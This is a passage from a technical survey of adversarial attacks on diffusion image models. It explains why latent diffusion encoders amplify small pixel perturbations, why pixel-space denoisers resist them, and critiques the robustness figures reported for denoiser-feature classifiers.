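| Perturbed by AdvDM | 24.50 dB | 15.2 | 0.592 |
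| Perturbed by Mist | 22.70 dB | 18.7 | 0.567 |
| Perturbed by PhotoGuard | 22.67 dB | 18.8 | 0.574 |
| Perturbed by Guo and colleagues' attack | 21.64 dB | 21.1 | 0.546 |

These errors include the perturbation itself, which can contribute up to 16 levels. Compression adds about 8.9 levels even on clean pictures. If the two were unrelated, they would combine to at most √(16² + 8.9²), or about 18.3 levels. AdvDM's error is below that, and the error from Guo and colleagues' attack is only slightly above it, so the tenfold change in the latent did not become a tenfold change in the pixels. As in the two-axis example, the decoder seems to reverse most of the encoder's amplification.

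The fall in SSIM also needs careful interpretation because the perturbations were visible. In Xue and colleagues' tests, the perturbed images had an SSIM of only 0.68 to 0.72 against the originals before any encoding.

### Attacking without the encoder

Xue and colleagues also ran PGD directly on the latent to try to increase the denoiser's error in predicting the noise. The predicted noise still looked reasonable when each latent value could change by up to 0.5 after normalization, nearly ten times the pixel budget. In further tests with three budgets, the largest 16 times the smallest, the edited pictures still resembled the decoded version of the attacked latent. They concluded that the denoiser is much more robust than the encoder, but their evidence is example pictures rather than error rates.

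Whether an attack changes the pixels or the latent, the edited picture resembles the decoding of the latent the denoiser received. The pixel attack succeeds because the encoder produces a latent that no longer matches the picture people see.

If the damage is in the latent, heavy noise should cover it along with the rest of the picture. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ACE, another protection method, at different noise levels and a budget of 8/255. The FID, which is higher when the edits are more disrupted, was 168 at timestep 100, 57 at timestep 500 and 10 at timestep 900. A method designed for heavier noise peaked at 158 at timestep 500 but fell to 7 at timestep 900.

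*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one person or object. Yang and colleagues applied an existing pixel attack to the latents instead, so that PGD could not use the encoder's gradients. The attacked latents decoded to pictures with an altered style, and the fine-tuned model generated pictures that looked much like those decoded pictures. They concluded that the attack is much weaker without the encoder's gradients.

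This was a small experiment, also judged from example pictures. The result could depend on how far the latents were allowed to move. A fairer test would measure how far the pixel attack moves them, then use that distance as the limit for the latent attack.

### How an attack on the denoiser ends up in the encoder

AdvDM's objective is the error in the noise guess, so it seems odd that its effect is mostly in the latent. The chain rule explains how this can happen. Let r be the error in the noise guess, J_E the encoder's Jacobian and J_D the denoiser's. For one timestep and one sample of noise, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

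∇L = 2 · √(a_t) · J_Eᵀ · J_Dᵀ · r

From right to left, J_Dᵀ converts the error into a direction in the latent, and J_Eᵀ converts it into a pixel change. If the encoder magnifies certain pixel changes, those changes get large gradients even when the denoiser is not very sensitive to the latent.

Xue and colleagues tested how much the denoiser's Jacobian, J_D, contributes by replacing it with the identity matrix, a shortcut known as score distillation. The attack still uses the denoiser's error but ignores how that error changes with the latent. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures at three edit strengths.

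| Attack | Weak edit | Medium edit | Strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.36 | 72.68 | 83.87 |
| AdvDM, full gradient | 251.82 | 254.32 | 297.33 |
| AdvDM, denoiser's Jacobian removed | 242.53 | 256.84 | 299.25 |

Leaving the denoiser's Jacobian out of the gradient did almost as much damage as using the full gradient, or slightly more, and cut the time per image from about 65 seconds to 30. An effective attack therefore doesn't need the Jacobian. The Jacobian might still be useful to an attacker, however, because computing it is unstable at low noise levels, which may have weakened the full-gradient attack.

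Xue and colleagues also reversed the objective, choosing perturbations that made the denoiser's noise prediction more accurate. The edited pictures still came out badly, but blurred. If the attack worked only by misleading the denoiser, this reversal should have made it harmless. They suggest that a lower error pulls the latent towards an average of the training pictures, which would explain the blur.

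### Amplification and the Jacobian

For small perturbations, the change in the latent is approximately Jδ, as in the attacks on VAEs described earlier. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The largest of them is the maximum latent amplification, before any normalization:

s_max = max over δ of ‖Jδ‖ / ‖δ‖

The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. When it is high, the map is badly conditioned, meaning that perturbations of the same length can change its output by very different amounts.

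Suppose an encoder turns two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, into two latent values:

z₁ = 3x₁ − 2x₂,  z₂ = 3x₂ − 2x₁

Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises both latent values by 0.1, but brightening the first and darkening the second by 0.1 changes them by +0.5 and −0.5. The singular values are 5 and 1, so the condition number is 5. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so ordinary pictures vary little in the direction that is stretched fivefold.

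A real encoder's Jacobian is too large to write out, with about 13 billion entries for a 512 × 512 picture and a 64 × 64 × 4 latent. *Conditioning Matters* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem for diffusion models with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by J and then by Jᵀ without storing either matrix. In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) becomes (13, −12) and then (313, −312), which is almost exactly the most sensitive direction. A feature-distance attack works in much the same way, because the gradient of ‖Jδ‖² is 2JᵀJδ.

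Random noise is a poor test of this sensitivity. The latent has 48 times fewer values than the picture, so to a first approximation, at least 98% of the perpendicular directions in pixel space don't affect it. Even if the encoder preserved length in all the others, random noise would keep only 1/√48 of its length, or about 14%. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) reports this kind of damping, with a measure of relative error rising about 40 times more slowly in the latent than in the pixels as the noise grew stronger. An attacker can still choose directions that do affect the latent.

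Qiu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the amplification account. They estimated Lipschitz constants for five VAE encoders. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constants for the mean μ ranged from 0.63 to 0.88, so small input changes should produce even smaller changes in μ. The constants for the standard deviation σ ranged from 3.9 to 12.8.

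These constants can be compatible with Xue and colleagues' tenfold ratio if they refer to l2 length, as Lipschitz constants usually do. Suppose a latent value is a weighted sum of the 192 numbers in an 8-by-8 colour patch, with every weight equal to +1/√192 or −1/√192. This map never increases the l2 length of a perturbation. But if an attacker moves every pixel value by 4/255 in the direction that raises the sum, the latent value moves about 14 (√192) times as far as any single pixel value. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.67, it would move about 9 times as far. This calculation leaves out normalization and the fact that real encoders combine information from overlapping areas. But it shows that an encoder can be vulnerable without lengthening any perturbation, because many small changes add up, as in the example with 1,000 weak coordinates.

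Qiu and colleagues exploited the sensitivity of σ by raising it until the noise that the VAE adds when sampling overwhelmed the content. The average cosine similarity between perturbed and clean latents was about 0.65 for earlier attacks and close to zero for theirs. An editor that uses μ without sampling would avoid this part of the attack. Their method also weakens the text prompt's influence on the denoiser, so not all of its success comes from the encoder.

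Bad conditioning can also hide a weakness. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, point out that singular values near zero shrink the gradients passing back through a layer, so an attack can stall before it finds the worst perturbation. They instead maximized

Δ_output · Σ_k Δ_k

where Δ_k is the change after layer k. If the gradient of the output change vanishes, the gradients from other layers can still guide the attack. On NVAE, the face model mentioned earlier, this attack changed the reconstructions about 38% to 57% more than previous attacks did.

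It gave no average improvement on an MAE whose layers had no extremely small singular values. An MAE therefore seems able to be fragile without severe ill-conditioning, although the singular values of separate layers do not determine those of the whole encoder. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not test Stable Diffusion's encoder.

### Too little noise in the latent

Older work on VAEs suggests another cause. A VAE's decoder is trained on latents with added noise, so it learns to produce similar pictures from nearby latents. The amount of noise depends on the weight β of the KL penalty. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ in one latent value adds kσ² to the reconstruction error. Training then looks for the σ that minimizes

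kσ² + (β/2) · (σ² − ln σ²)

which gives σ² = β / (β + 2k). With k = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 when β is 1, but only 0.0007 when β is one millionth, roughly the weight that Rombach and colleagues used. A shift of 0.01 in the latent would be lost in the noise of the first VAE but equals 14 standard deviations in the second. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same argument with a two-dimensional example, in which a weak penalty leads to almost noiseless latents that are easily disrupted.

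This explains why a decoder might respond strongly to small shifts in the latent, but not why the encoder produces large ones. In ordinary VAE training, the encoder receives only clean pictures, and the loss does not directly penalize a jump in the mean μ when a picture changes slightly. A strong KL penalty limits such jumps by keeping μ close to zero. This fits Kuzina and colleagues' finding that a higher KL weight reduced the change in the latent, though it did not protect the reconstructions.

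*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) compares Stable Diffusion's VAE with an adversarially trained version. As the input image moves along two random directions, the adversarially trained VAE's latent changes more smoothly than the original's. The encoder's sensitivity therefore depends partly on its training.

### A predictive pattern or a badly conditioned map?

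The decoder turns the perturbation into visible content, so the latent carries it as information about the picture. But that doesn't make the perturbation a non-robust feature, because a decoder turns any latent into a picture, even a latent that no natural picture would produce.

Predictive patterns could contribute to this vulnerability even though the autoencoder has no hidden patches to fill in. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is trained with a perceptual loss as well as a pixel loss. The latent cannot store every blade of grass, so it might record only that an area is grassy, and the decoder would fill in suitable texture. If the encoder detects grass by its fine grain, an attacker could add a faint version of that grain and make the decoder produce visible grass. The grain would then be a non-robust feature, because it predicts larger content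 in ordinary pictures but can be added with a small change.

If the encoder is badly conditioned, even a perturbation that isn't predictive of anything could move the latent far along a direction where the latents of ordinary pictures rarely vary. The decoder would then produce meaningless blotches or stripes.

Testing whether the perturbation transfers between two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights would help separate these explanations. If the perturbation uses a predictive pattern, it should transfer, and both autoencoders should decode it into similar content.

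Successful transfer of an attack between two encoders would not prove that they rely on the same non-robust features, because the data can also make both encoders badly conditioned in the same way. Suppose fine stripes vary by 0.01 in ordinary pictures and overall brightness varies by 0.3. An encoder that gives both the same spread in the latent has to amplify stripes 30 times as much as brightness. Every encoder trained this way would be sensitive to stripes, even if stripes predicted nothing else about the picture.

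The relearning test suggested earlier for MAEs could distinguish this case from a predictive pattern. Here, the attacker would perturb one picture until its latent resembled another picture's, and a new autoencoder would then learn to produce the second picture from the perturbed first one.

### What transfer tests have found

Existing transfer tests mostly involve related encoders. Xue and colleagues report that attacks made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 work on versions 1.5 and 2.1, but Guo and colleagues describe the VAE of version 2.0 as essentially a fine-tuned copy of the one in version 1.5. Guo and colleagues also found that attacks made with the VAEs of versions 1.4 and 1.5 gave almost identical results. They took this as a sign that the weakness comes from the structure of VAEs in general, though a simpler explanation is that the two encoders are nearly the same.

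Guo and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion XL is more useful because that model's encoder is not just a fine-tuned copy. Their attack again did more damage than four others. However, they rescaled the scores to give the best attack a 1 every time, so the results rank the attacks but don't show how much of the damage transferred.

*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) offers a closer comparison. Its attacks try to remove or forge watermarks by changing the latents of VQ-VAEs, autoencoders that round their latents to entries in a fixed vocabulary. The attacks worked best when the attacker had the exact encoder, less well with an encoder of the same architecture, and worst with an unrelated one. This suggests that the perturbations rely at least partly on details of one trained encoder. However, the rounding may affect transfer, and removing a watermark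 is not the same as changing visible content.

Results conflict on whether protective perturbations transfer between whole editing systems. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that they transfer poorly between different architectures. Reconstructing the perturbed pictures with a diffusion transformer before editing lowered the FID of the edits by 50% to 70%. The method also adds light noise before the reconstruction, which could itself remove some of the perturbation. *BlurGuard* (2025), however, reports successful transfer from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to two newer diffusion models and to SimSwap, a face-swapping model that doesn't use diffusion.

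*IPV-Bench* (2026) found that attacks did not transfer reliably between image-to-video models. But the attacks often failed even on the model they were made for, and random perturbations did about as well, so the lack of transfer is weak evidence about whether encoders share weaknesses.

These experiments suggest that some of the sensitivity is specific to one encoder and some is shared between encoders. None of them isolates the effect of training the same encoder twice, and they do not show whether the shared part predicts anything about pictures.

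### Newer encoders

Recent autoencoders are designed to make latents easier for a diffusion model to learn from. Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RoAR-VAE*, trained an encoder so that other networks could recover both the picture and the features of a pretrained encoder from its latent after heavy noise. For a latent direction with variance v, the ratio of signal to noise at noise level t is

(1 − t)² · v / t²

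Halfway through the noising process, at t = 0.5, a direction's signal-to-noise ratio equals its variance v. A direction with variance 4 remains readable, but one with variance 0.04 is mostly noise. Training therefore favours storing important content in directions with high variance.

This could make attacks harder, because faking such content would require a larger change in the latent. But an encoder that represents the content with larger differences in the latent may also amplify the pixel changes that imitate it. Measuring how well the latent tolerates noise therefore can't replace testing the encoder with an attack on the pixels.

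Some systems use a pretrained vision encoder instead of a VAE, and the choice of encoder affects how easy they are to attack. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* mostly uses a frozen DINOv2, which Pulfer and colleagues attacked successfully through its patch tokens, but an attack that works well on classification may not work as well on reconstruction. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* reports that combining several of the last layers gives the decoder more fine detail, and this could also give an attacker more ways to change the picture.

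The decoder can add another weakness. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) found that adding mild random noise to a latent built on pretrained encoders made reconstructions much worse. Fine-tuning the decoder with varying amounts of noise largely solved the problem, with little loss on clean latents. The test used random noise in the latent, whereas an attacker would perturb the pixels and search for the direction that causes the most damage through the encoder and decoder together.

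## Why denoising networks are harder to attack, and how far that holds

In latent diffusion models, most of the vulnerability comes from the encoder that compresses the image. A pixel-space diffusion model has no such encoder, so an attacker has to mislead the denoiser itself, which seems to be harder. Researchers usually give two reasons for this. The model adds fresh random noise to the image before the denoiser processes it, and training at many noise levels teaches the denoiser to ignore small perturbations.

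### How much of a perturbation the noise covers

On a diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to 0.063. The noising formula shrinks this change by the same factor as the image. The table compares the shrunken change with the added noise, using the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues.

| Timestep | Perturbation per value | Noise per value | Noise ÷ perturbation |
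|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 0.060 | 0.29 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.96 | 55 |

At step 10 the perturbation is larger than the noise, while at step 500 it is far too small to find in any single value. But a denoiser can combine evidence from the whole picture, so what matters is the length of the scaled perturbation in units of the noise:

s = √(a_t) · ‖δ‖ / √(1 − a_t)

When every value in a CIFAR image changes by the full budget, s is 11.4 at step 90 and 1.0 at step 500. A 256-by-256 image has 64 times as many values, so its s is still 8.1 at step 500, and the perturbation remains easy to detect.

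Random noise does provide one guarantee, which holds for any network, however fragile. If a classifier is right on a share p of the noise draws for a clean picture, then for the perturbed picture it is right on a share of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A defense called randomized smoothing relies on this bound. For the CIFAR picture at step 500, a classifier that is right on 90% of draws must stay right on at least 60%. At step 90, or for the larger picture, the bound is practically zero. Any robustness there has to come from what the network has learned, unless the attack was simply a poor one.

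### What training on noise teaches

To see how training could help, suppose that the strength of some pattern varies from picture to picture with variance v and follows a normal distribution. The denoiser with the lowest squared error then passes on only a fraction of any change in that pattern:

a_t · v / (a_t · v + 1 − a_t)

The fraction is always below 1 and is smallest for patterns that vary little. In the earlier example, fine stripes varied by 0.01 and overall brightness by 0.3. If we treat these as two independent numbers, the ideal denoiser at step 90 passes on 49% of a change in brightness but only 0.1% of a change in the stripes. The encoder in that example instead magnified the stripes more than the brightness.

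But real pictures don't follow a normal distribution, and a noisy input sometimes fits several distinct clean values. If a value is always either +0.5 or −0.5, the ideal estimate near the midpoint changes 2.7 times as much as the input at step 90, and about 130 times as much at step 10. So even a perfect denoiser can magnify a change to an ambiguous picture, especially when the noise is light.

### Attacks that failed on pixel-space models

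Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, pointed out that earlier attacks had all targeted latent diffusion models, and tried those attacks on pixel-space models. They used PGD to perturb images so that the denoiser's noise prediction error increased, then edited the perturbed images with SDEdit, which adds noise up to a chosen timestep and denoises the result. The table gives the FID of the edits.

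| Model | Type | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

At 8/255, the attack raised the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4's edits from 44 to 178, but that of Guided Diffusion's edits only from 109 to 110. A score comparing the content of Guided Diffusion's edits with that of the originals stayed at 0.90. At 16/255, Guided Diffusion's SSIM fell from 0.66 to 0.57, so the perturbation had some effect.

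The result for stage II of DeepFloyd IF is weaker evidence than the others. That model enlarges a 64-by-64 copy of the picture, and Xue and Chen did not perturb the copy in their attack, so the model always had a clean version of the content to work from.

They also tried an improved targeted attack and an attack that runs gradients through the entire editing process. Both failed, judging by example pictures. They explain that a pixel-space denoiser receives the small perturbation mixed with random noise, which it is trained to handle, whereas a latent model's encoder may have enlarged the perturbation before the noise is added.

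Their purification tests, in which a diffusion model cleaned protected pictures before editing, support the view that the noise has to enter before the encoder. Edits of pictures that AdvDM had perturbed at 16/255 had an FID of 297, compared with 166 for unprotected pictures. Purifying with DeepFloyd IF lowered the FID to 161, but purifying with a latent diffusion model, which adds its noise after the encoder and so evidently too late, left it at 300. Resizing explains part of the difference, since the DeepFloyd procedure also shrinks the picture and enlarges it again. Cropping and resizing alone lowered the FID to 210.

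### An attack on the denoiser's internal features

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, responded with an attack that does not use the noise prediction. It adds noise to the clean and perturbed images, runs both through the denoiser, and adjusts the perturbation to increase the distance between their activations in the middle block, where spatial resolution is lowest. This distance is computed from the activations' means and covariances, as in FID. At each of its 300 steps, the attack samples a new timestep between 0 and 500 and separate noise for the two images.

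Shih and colleagues tested the attack on three pixel-space models, trained on churches, cats and faces. They used 30 pictures per model and started the edits from step 500. Editing the perturbed pictures produced corrupted images or unrelated content. They also ran PGD on the noise-prediction error, as Xue and Chen had, and it damaged the edits less even though it altered the input pictures more visibly. The same models therefore looked robust or vulnerable depending on the attack objective.

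The noise-prediction error seems to be a particularly bad objective for this purpose. Suppose the denoiser erases the perturbation perfectly and restores the original picture. It must then have counted the perturbation as noise, so its guess is

e + √( a_t / (1 − a_t) ) · δ

and differs from the true noise e. If the denoiser instead keeps the perturbation in the restored picture, its guess is exactly e and the error is zero. PGD can thus raise this loss by finding perturbations that the denoiser removes, which do no harm to the edit. Xue and Chen noticed something similar in their pictures, where editing seemed to clean the perturbations away.

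*DIA* (Hong, 2025) gives a related reason why earlier attacks such as AdvDM are weak: their objectives don't match the series of denoising steps that an editor runs. Its own attack targets the whole path of a deterministic editing method. The end-to-end attack that Xue and Chen tried doesn't have this mismatch, so its failure is better evidence of robustness. But gradients through a long chain of random denoising steps are unreliable, and Xue and Chen give no scores for that attack.

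The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they constrained their attacks differently. Xue and Chen limited the change to each pixel value, whereas Shih and colleagues limited the change in a pretrained classifier's activations, with attack steps of up to 100/255. A second version of Shih and colleagues' attack searches through the latent of a VAE to make the changes look more natural. Against latent diffusion, this version produced pictures with an average SSIM of only 0.61 to 0.82 relative to the originals, depending on the type of picture. They acknowledge that their perturbations on pixel-space models don't yet look as good as those on latent models. In a poster about the work, they describe pixel-space models as resistant to pixel-level attacks but open to "perceptual level" ones.

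A failed attack is evidence only about the objective, budget and search method it used. Xue and Chen found that a standard attack which ruins latent diffusion at 4/255 does almost nothing to these pixel-space models at 16/255, but a harmful perturbation could still exist within that larger budget. Running the middle-block attack on Guided Diffusion under an l-infinity budget of 8/255 would be a direct check, but neither study includes it.

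The new attack also transferred. Perturbations made on the church model were only slightly less effective on a model trained on bedrooms, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights. The two models might share non-robust features, or their similar designs might make them sensitive to the same kinds of change.

### Classifiers built on denoiser features

A classifier can use a denoiser's features after a single denoising step, whereas an editor has to run many. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) tested how robust these features are without adversarial training. They extracted the features from one block of a frozen denoiser at a fixed timestep, much as Xiang, Yang and colleagues had, and trained a small head on them, either a single linear layer or a single attention layer. The diffusion models had been trained without labels.

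On ImageNet, a linear head on block 24 at step 90 reached 61.9% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under ten-step PGD. An attention head on the same block at step 150 reached 74.3% on clean images and 39.0% under attack. The accuracies under attack are high for a model with no defensive training, since attacks easily defeat most ordinary encoders.

For CIFAR-10 they used Ho and colleagues' model, so the noise can be compared with a perturbation of 8/255. Yagoda and colleagues don't state their budget. The table gives accuracy in percent for heads on block 8 under a 20-step PGD attack.

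| Timestep | Noise ÷ 8/255 perturbation | Attention, clean | Attention, PGD-20 | Linear, clean | Linear, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 88 | 2 | 81 | 61 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 85 | 25 | 77 | 49 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 81 | 34 | – | – |
| 90 | 4.9 | 73 | 39 | 64 | 35 |

The results for the attention heads are what we would expect if noise hides the perturbation. With very little noise they have almost no robustness, and adding noise makes them more robust but lowers their clean accuracy. The linear heads, in contrast, are most accurate under attack at the timestep with the least noise.

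Yagoda and colleagues conclude that the timestep matters more than the choice of block. Averaged over blocks, accuracy under stronger attacks rises until about step 150 and then declines, while accuracy under weaker attacks mostly falls as noise increases. Blocks 7 and 8 are usually the best, but the choice between them can matter a great deal. At step 10, a linear head on block 8 had 61% accuracy under PGD-20 and one on block 7 had 6%, although the two had almost the same clean accuracy.

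They also built object detectors on the features. At step 60, attacks on the classification part of a convolutional detector reduced its score on a standard benchmark from 59.24 to 36.46. At step 120, the convolutional and attention versions have identical scores in all four results columns, which looks like a copying error.

### Scores that do not fit together

The more detailed CIFAR-10 results come from tests that break several of the evaluation rules described earlier. The table compares four of the heads, all on block 8, with a supervised vision transformer. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

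| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, step 10 | 81.00 | 72.38 | 81.27 | 60.64 | 59.55 | 4.00 |
| Linear, step 30 | 77.00 | 64.94 | 77.35 | 49.19 | 40.93 | 5.00 |
| Attention, step 50 | 81.00 | 47.52 | 80.96 | 34.05 | 33.40 | 46.00 |
| Attention, step 90 | 73.00 | 47.98 | 73.79 | 39.43 | 44.38 | 56.00 |
| Supervised | 97.88 | 44.01 | 52.04 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

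Ten steps of PGD (PGD-10) had no measurable effect on any of the diffusion classifiers. In three of the four rows, accuracy rose slightly, which random noise or rounding could explain. A one-step attack did much more damage, so the ten-step attack must have been badly set up. The supervised model's results confirm this, because PGD-10 left it with 52% accuracy and PGD-20 with almost none. Doubling the number of steps rarely matters so much unless the step size or some other setting also changes. Yagoda and colleagues print the PGD update with the raw gradient instead of its sign, which would make the steps tiny when gradients are small, but it is unclear whether their code did the same.

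This casts doubt on the ImageNet results as well, since PGD-10 is the only attack in that test. It did lower accuracy by 16 and 35 points, but 46.3% and 39.0% are only upper limits on accuracy under attack.

The linear head at step 30 has 49% accuracy under PGD-20 but 5% under AutoAttack. If the AutoAttack result is accurate, PGD missed most of the harmful perturbations, perhaps because of masked gradients, and the linear heads' strange advantage at low noise is not real. However, AutoAttack can underestimate the robustness of a randomized classifier if it counts any single mistake as a success.

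For the attention heads, the error goes the other way. The head at step 90 has 39% accuracy under PGD-20, 44% under Auto-PGD and 56% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD. One possible reason is the problem Liu and colleagues found with DiffPure, where many of AutoAttack's perturbations failed on new noise. Chance may also contribute. The AutoAttack and clean scores for the diffusion classifiers are all whole numbers, which would fit a sample of 100 pictures, and a score of 56% would then have a standard error of about 5 points. But accuracy is about 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under Auto-PGD for all three attention heads in the paper's results, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

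Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested one of these heads, the attention head at step 50, with an attack that averages over the noise. Its accuracy fell from the published 46.0% to 17.3%, half its accuracy under PGD-20. Li and colleagues had measured a lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.41% under AutoAttack at 4/255, using a linear probe on features from a different denoiser.

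Much of the robustness that Yagoda and colleagues reported thus came from using attacks that work poorly against randomness. Their results with attention heads suggest that more noise makes standard attacks less effective, but they don't show that denoiser features are more robust than supervised ones given the same noise, because the supervised transformer received clean images. A supervised classifier trained and tested on noisy images would have been a fairer comparison.

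### Holding the noise fixed

Huang, Chen and Lin tested a linear probe on EDM, a newer pixel-space diffusion model, using CIFAR-10. They used the same noise every time to separate the protection that random noise gives from the properties of the network. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 1.6 times the size of an 8/255 perturbation if pixels run from −1 to 1.

The probe withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary supervised network did, but it was far less robust than an adversarially trained network against larger ones. Some of the robustness therefore comes from the denoiser's features, not from random noise. Huang, Chen and Lin describe the features as "partially robust" and conclude that they still need adversarial training.

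Their measurements of the representation are consistent with this. An attack moved the denoiser's features less than the supervised network's but more than the adversarially trained network's. The denoiser also spread the features of different pictures more evenly than either classifier did, so its resistance to attacks did not come simply from giving every picture a similar representation.

### Which frequencies the features depend on

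Huang, Chen and Lin attacked three models with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 and computed the average strength of each frequency in the perturbations. Perturbations against the denoiser features contained relatively little high-frequency detail, and resembled those against an adversarially trained network more than those against an ordinary one. We might have expected the denoiser to share the weakness that Huang, Dong and colleagues had found earlier in a fine-tuned MAE, which depends heavily on medium and high frequencies, because both models learn by restoring pixels.

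The formula for the ideal denoiser predicts that a denoiser will rely little on fine detail. The added noise is equally strong at all frequencies, and fine detail varies least in photographs, so the noise obscures it first. An MAE receives its visible patches without any noise, so its training doesn't discourage the use of fine detail in the same way.

The comparison has limits. Huang, Chen and Lin rescaled each frequency map to run from 0 to 1, so the maps show which frequencies matter most to a model but not how sensitive it is overall. They also didn't attack an MAE in the same experiment. On ImageNet, they used a latent diffusion model, whose encoder also affects the perturbations, and the contrast with the ordinary network was less clear at high frequencies.

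Another of their experiments suggests that learning to restore pictures contributes something beyond exposure to noisy inputs. They trained a classifier with the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder half, on pictures with the same amount of noise, and it was about as accurate as the probe on denoiser features. They then used each set of features to guide the adversarial training of a separate network. Guidance from the denoiser raised that network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 64.09%, while guidance from the noisy classifier lowered it to 62.62% and made the network more sensitive to medium and high frequencies. The differences are small, and the test is indirect.

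### Missing features or hidden ones

Whether noise removes a non-robust feature depends on how much the pattern varies in ordinary pictures. Noise of 0.29 will probably hide a stripe pattern that varies by 0.01. But the feature in the earlier example with 1,000 weak coordinates survives, because each coordinate varies by as much as 1. At step 500, the sum of the noised coordinates has a mean of 28·y and a standard deviation of 31.6, so its sign still matches the label 81% of the time. The noise weakens the evidence and the attack equally, so if an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label before the noise is added, the sign is wrong 81% of the time.

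Denoisers probably lack some of the non-robust features that other encoders use, particularly very faint, fine-grained ones. The frequency results and the mild robustness that remains when the noise is fixed both suggest this. A denoiser can't rely on such patterns at heavy noise levels, and because it uses the same weights at all levels, it may rely on them less at lighter ones too.

But the evidence doesn't support the claim that denoisers have no non-robust features. The attention head at step 10 had 2% accuracy under PGD-20, so features taken at light noise can be very fragile. Li and colleagues' relearning experiment with diffusion encoders suggests that some of this fragility may involve predictive patterns, although robust features may have leaked into the experiment's images. At light noise, random draws seem to hide remaining weaknesses in the denoiser. At heavy noise, the fragile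 patterns that remain are more likely to be broad ones that vary a lot in ordinary images, and an attack limited to changes of a few brightness levels is less able to reverse them. Repeating the relearning experiment at several timesteps, with robust features controlled for, would show how quickly the predictive part of the fragility fades as noise increases.

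## What happens when training or inputs are changed

A defense can also test what causes a vulnerability. If an encoder is vulnerable because it relies on non-robust features or fine detail, or because it amplifies small changes in its input, removing that cause should make it harder to attack. But most defenses change several things at once, so a gain in robustness often has more than one possible explanation.

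### Filling the frequencies that attacks use

Huang, Dong and colleagues traced MAE's fragility to its dependence on medium and high frequencies, and their remedy fills those frequencies with learned patterns. They sorted the training images into 1,000 clusters by their representations. For each cluster they learned one pattern, called a prompt, that lowers the classification loss on its images. At test time, the system finds the cluster k nearest to the image's representation and computes

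x_p = FFT⁻¹( FFT(x) + m · p_k )

where FFT is the Fourier transform, p_k is the cluster's prompt and m is a mask that blocks the low frequencies. The system then adds up the class scores for the original image and the prompted one.

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the prompts raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned MAE from 1.9% to 69.3% under PGD, but only from 0.0% to 15.9% under AutoAttack. PGD evidently missed most of the harmful perturbations, perhaps because picking the nearest cluster provides no usable gradient. The prompts also lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 82.7%.

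To test whether the robustness came from masked gradients, Huang, Dong and colleagues replaced the choice of cluster with a smooth, random approximation that an attacker can differentiate. Accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack, but rose from 56.8% to 68.6% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They conclude that masked gradients don't explain the robustness. But an attack with better gradients should lower accuracy at least as much, so the rise suggests that the randomness interfered with the attack. The 14.0% is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who knows the prompts.

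The prompts also can't work quite as intended, because the Fourier transform is linear, so adding a prompt to the spectrum is the same as adding a fixed pattern to the pixels. This leaves the perturbation unchanged unless the perturbation alters the choice of cluster, and the attacker can still change the image by as much as before.

The prompts could instead work by adding evidence for the right class. In the earlier example with 1,000 weak coordinates, a prompt that shifted every coordinate by 0.2 towards the correct label would cancel the attack exactly. Picking that prompt requires the label, so the step that chooses a cluster acts as a second classifier, which the attacker must also fool. With a single prompt for all images, which removes this choice, accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.8%.

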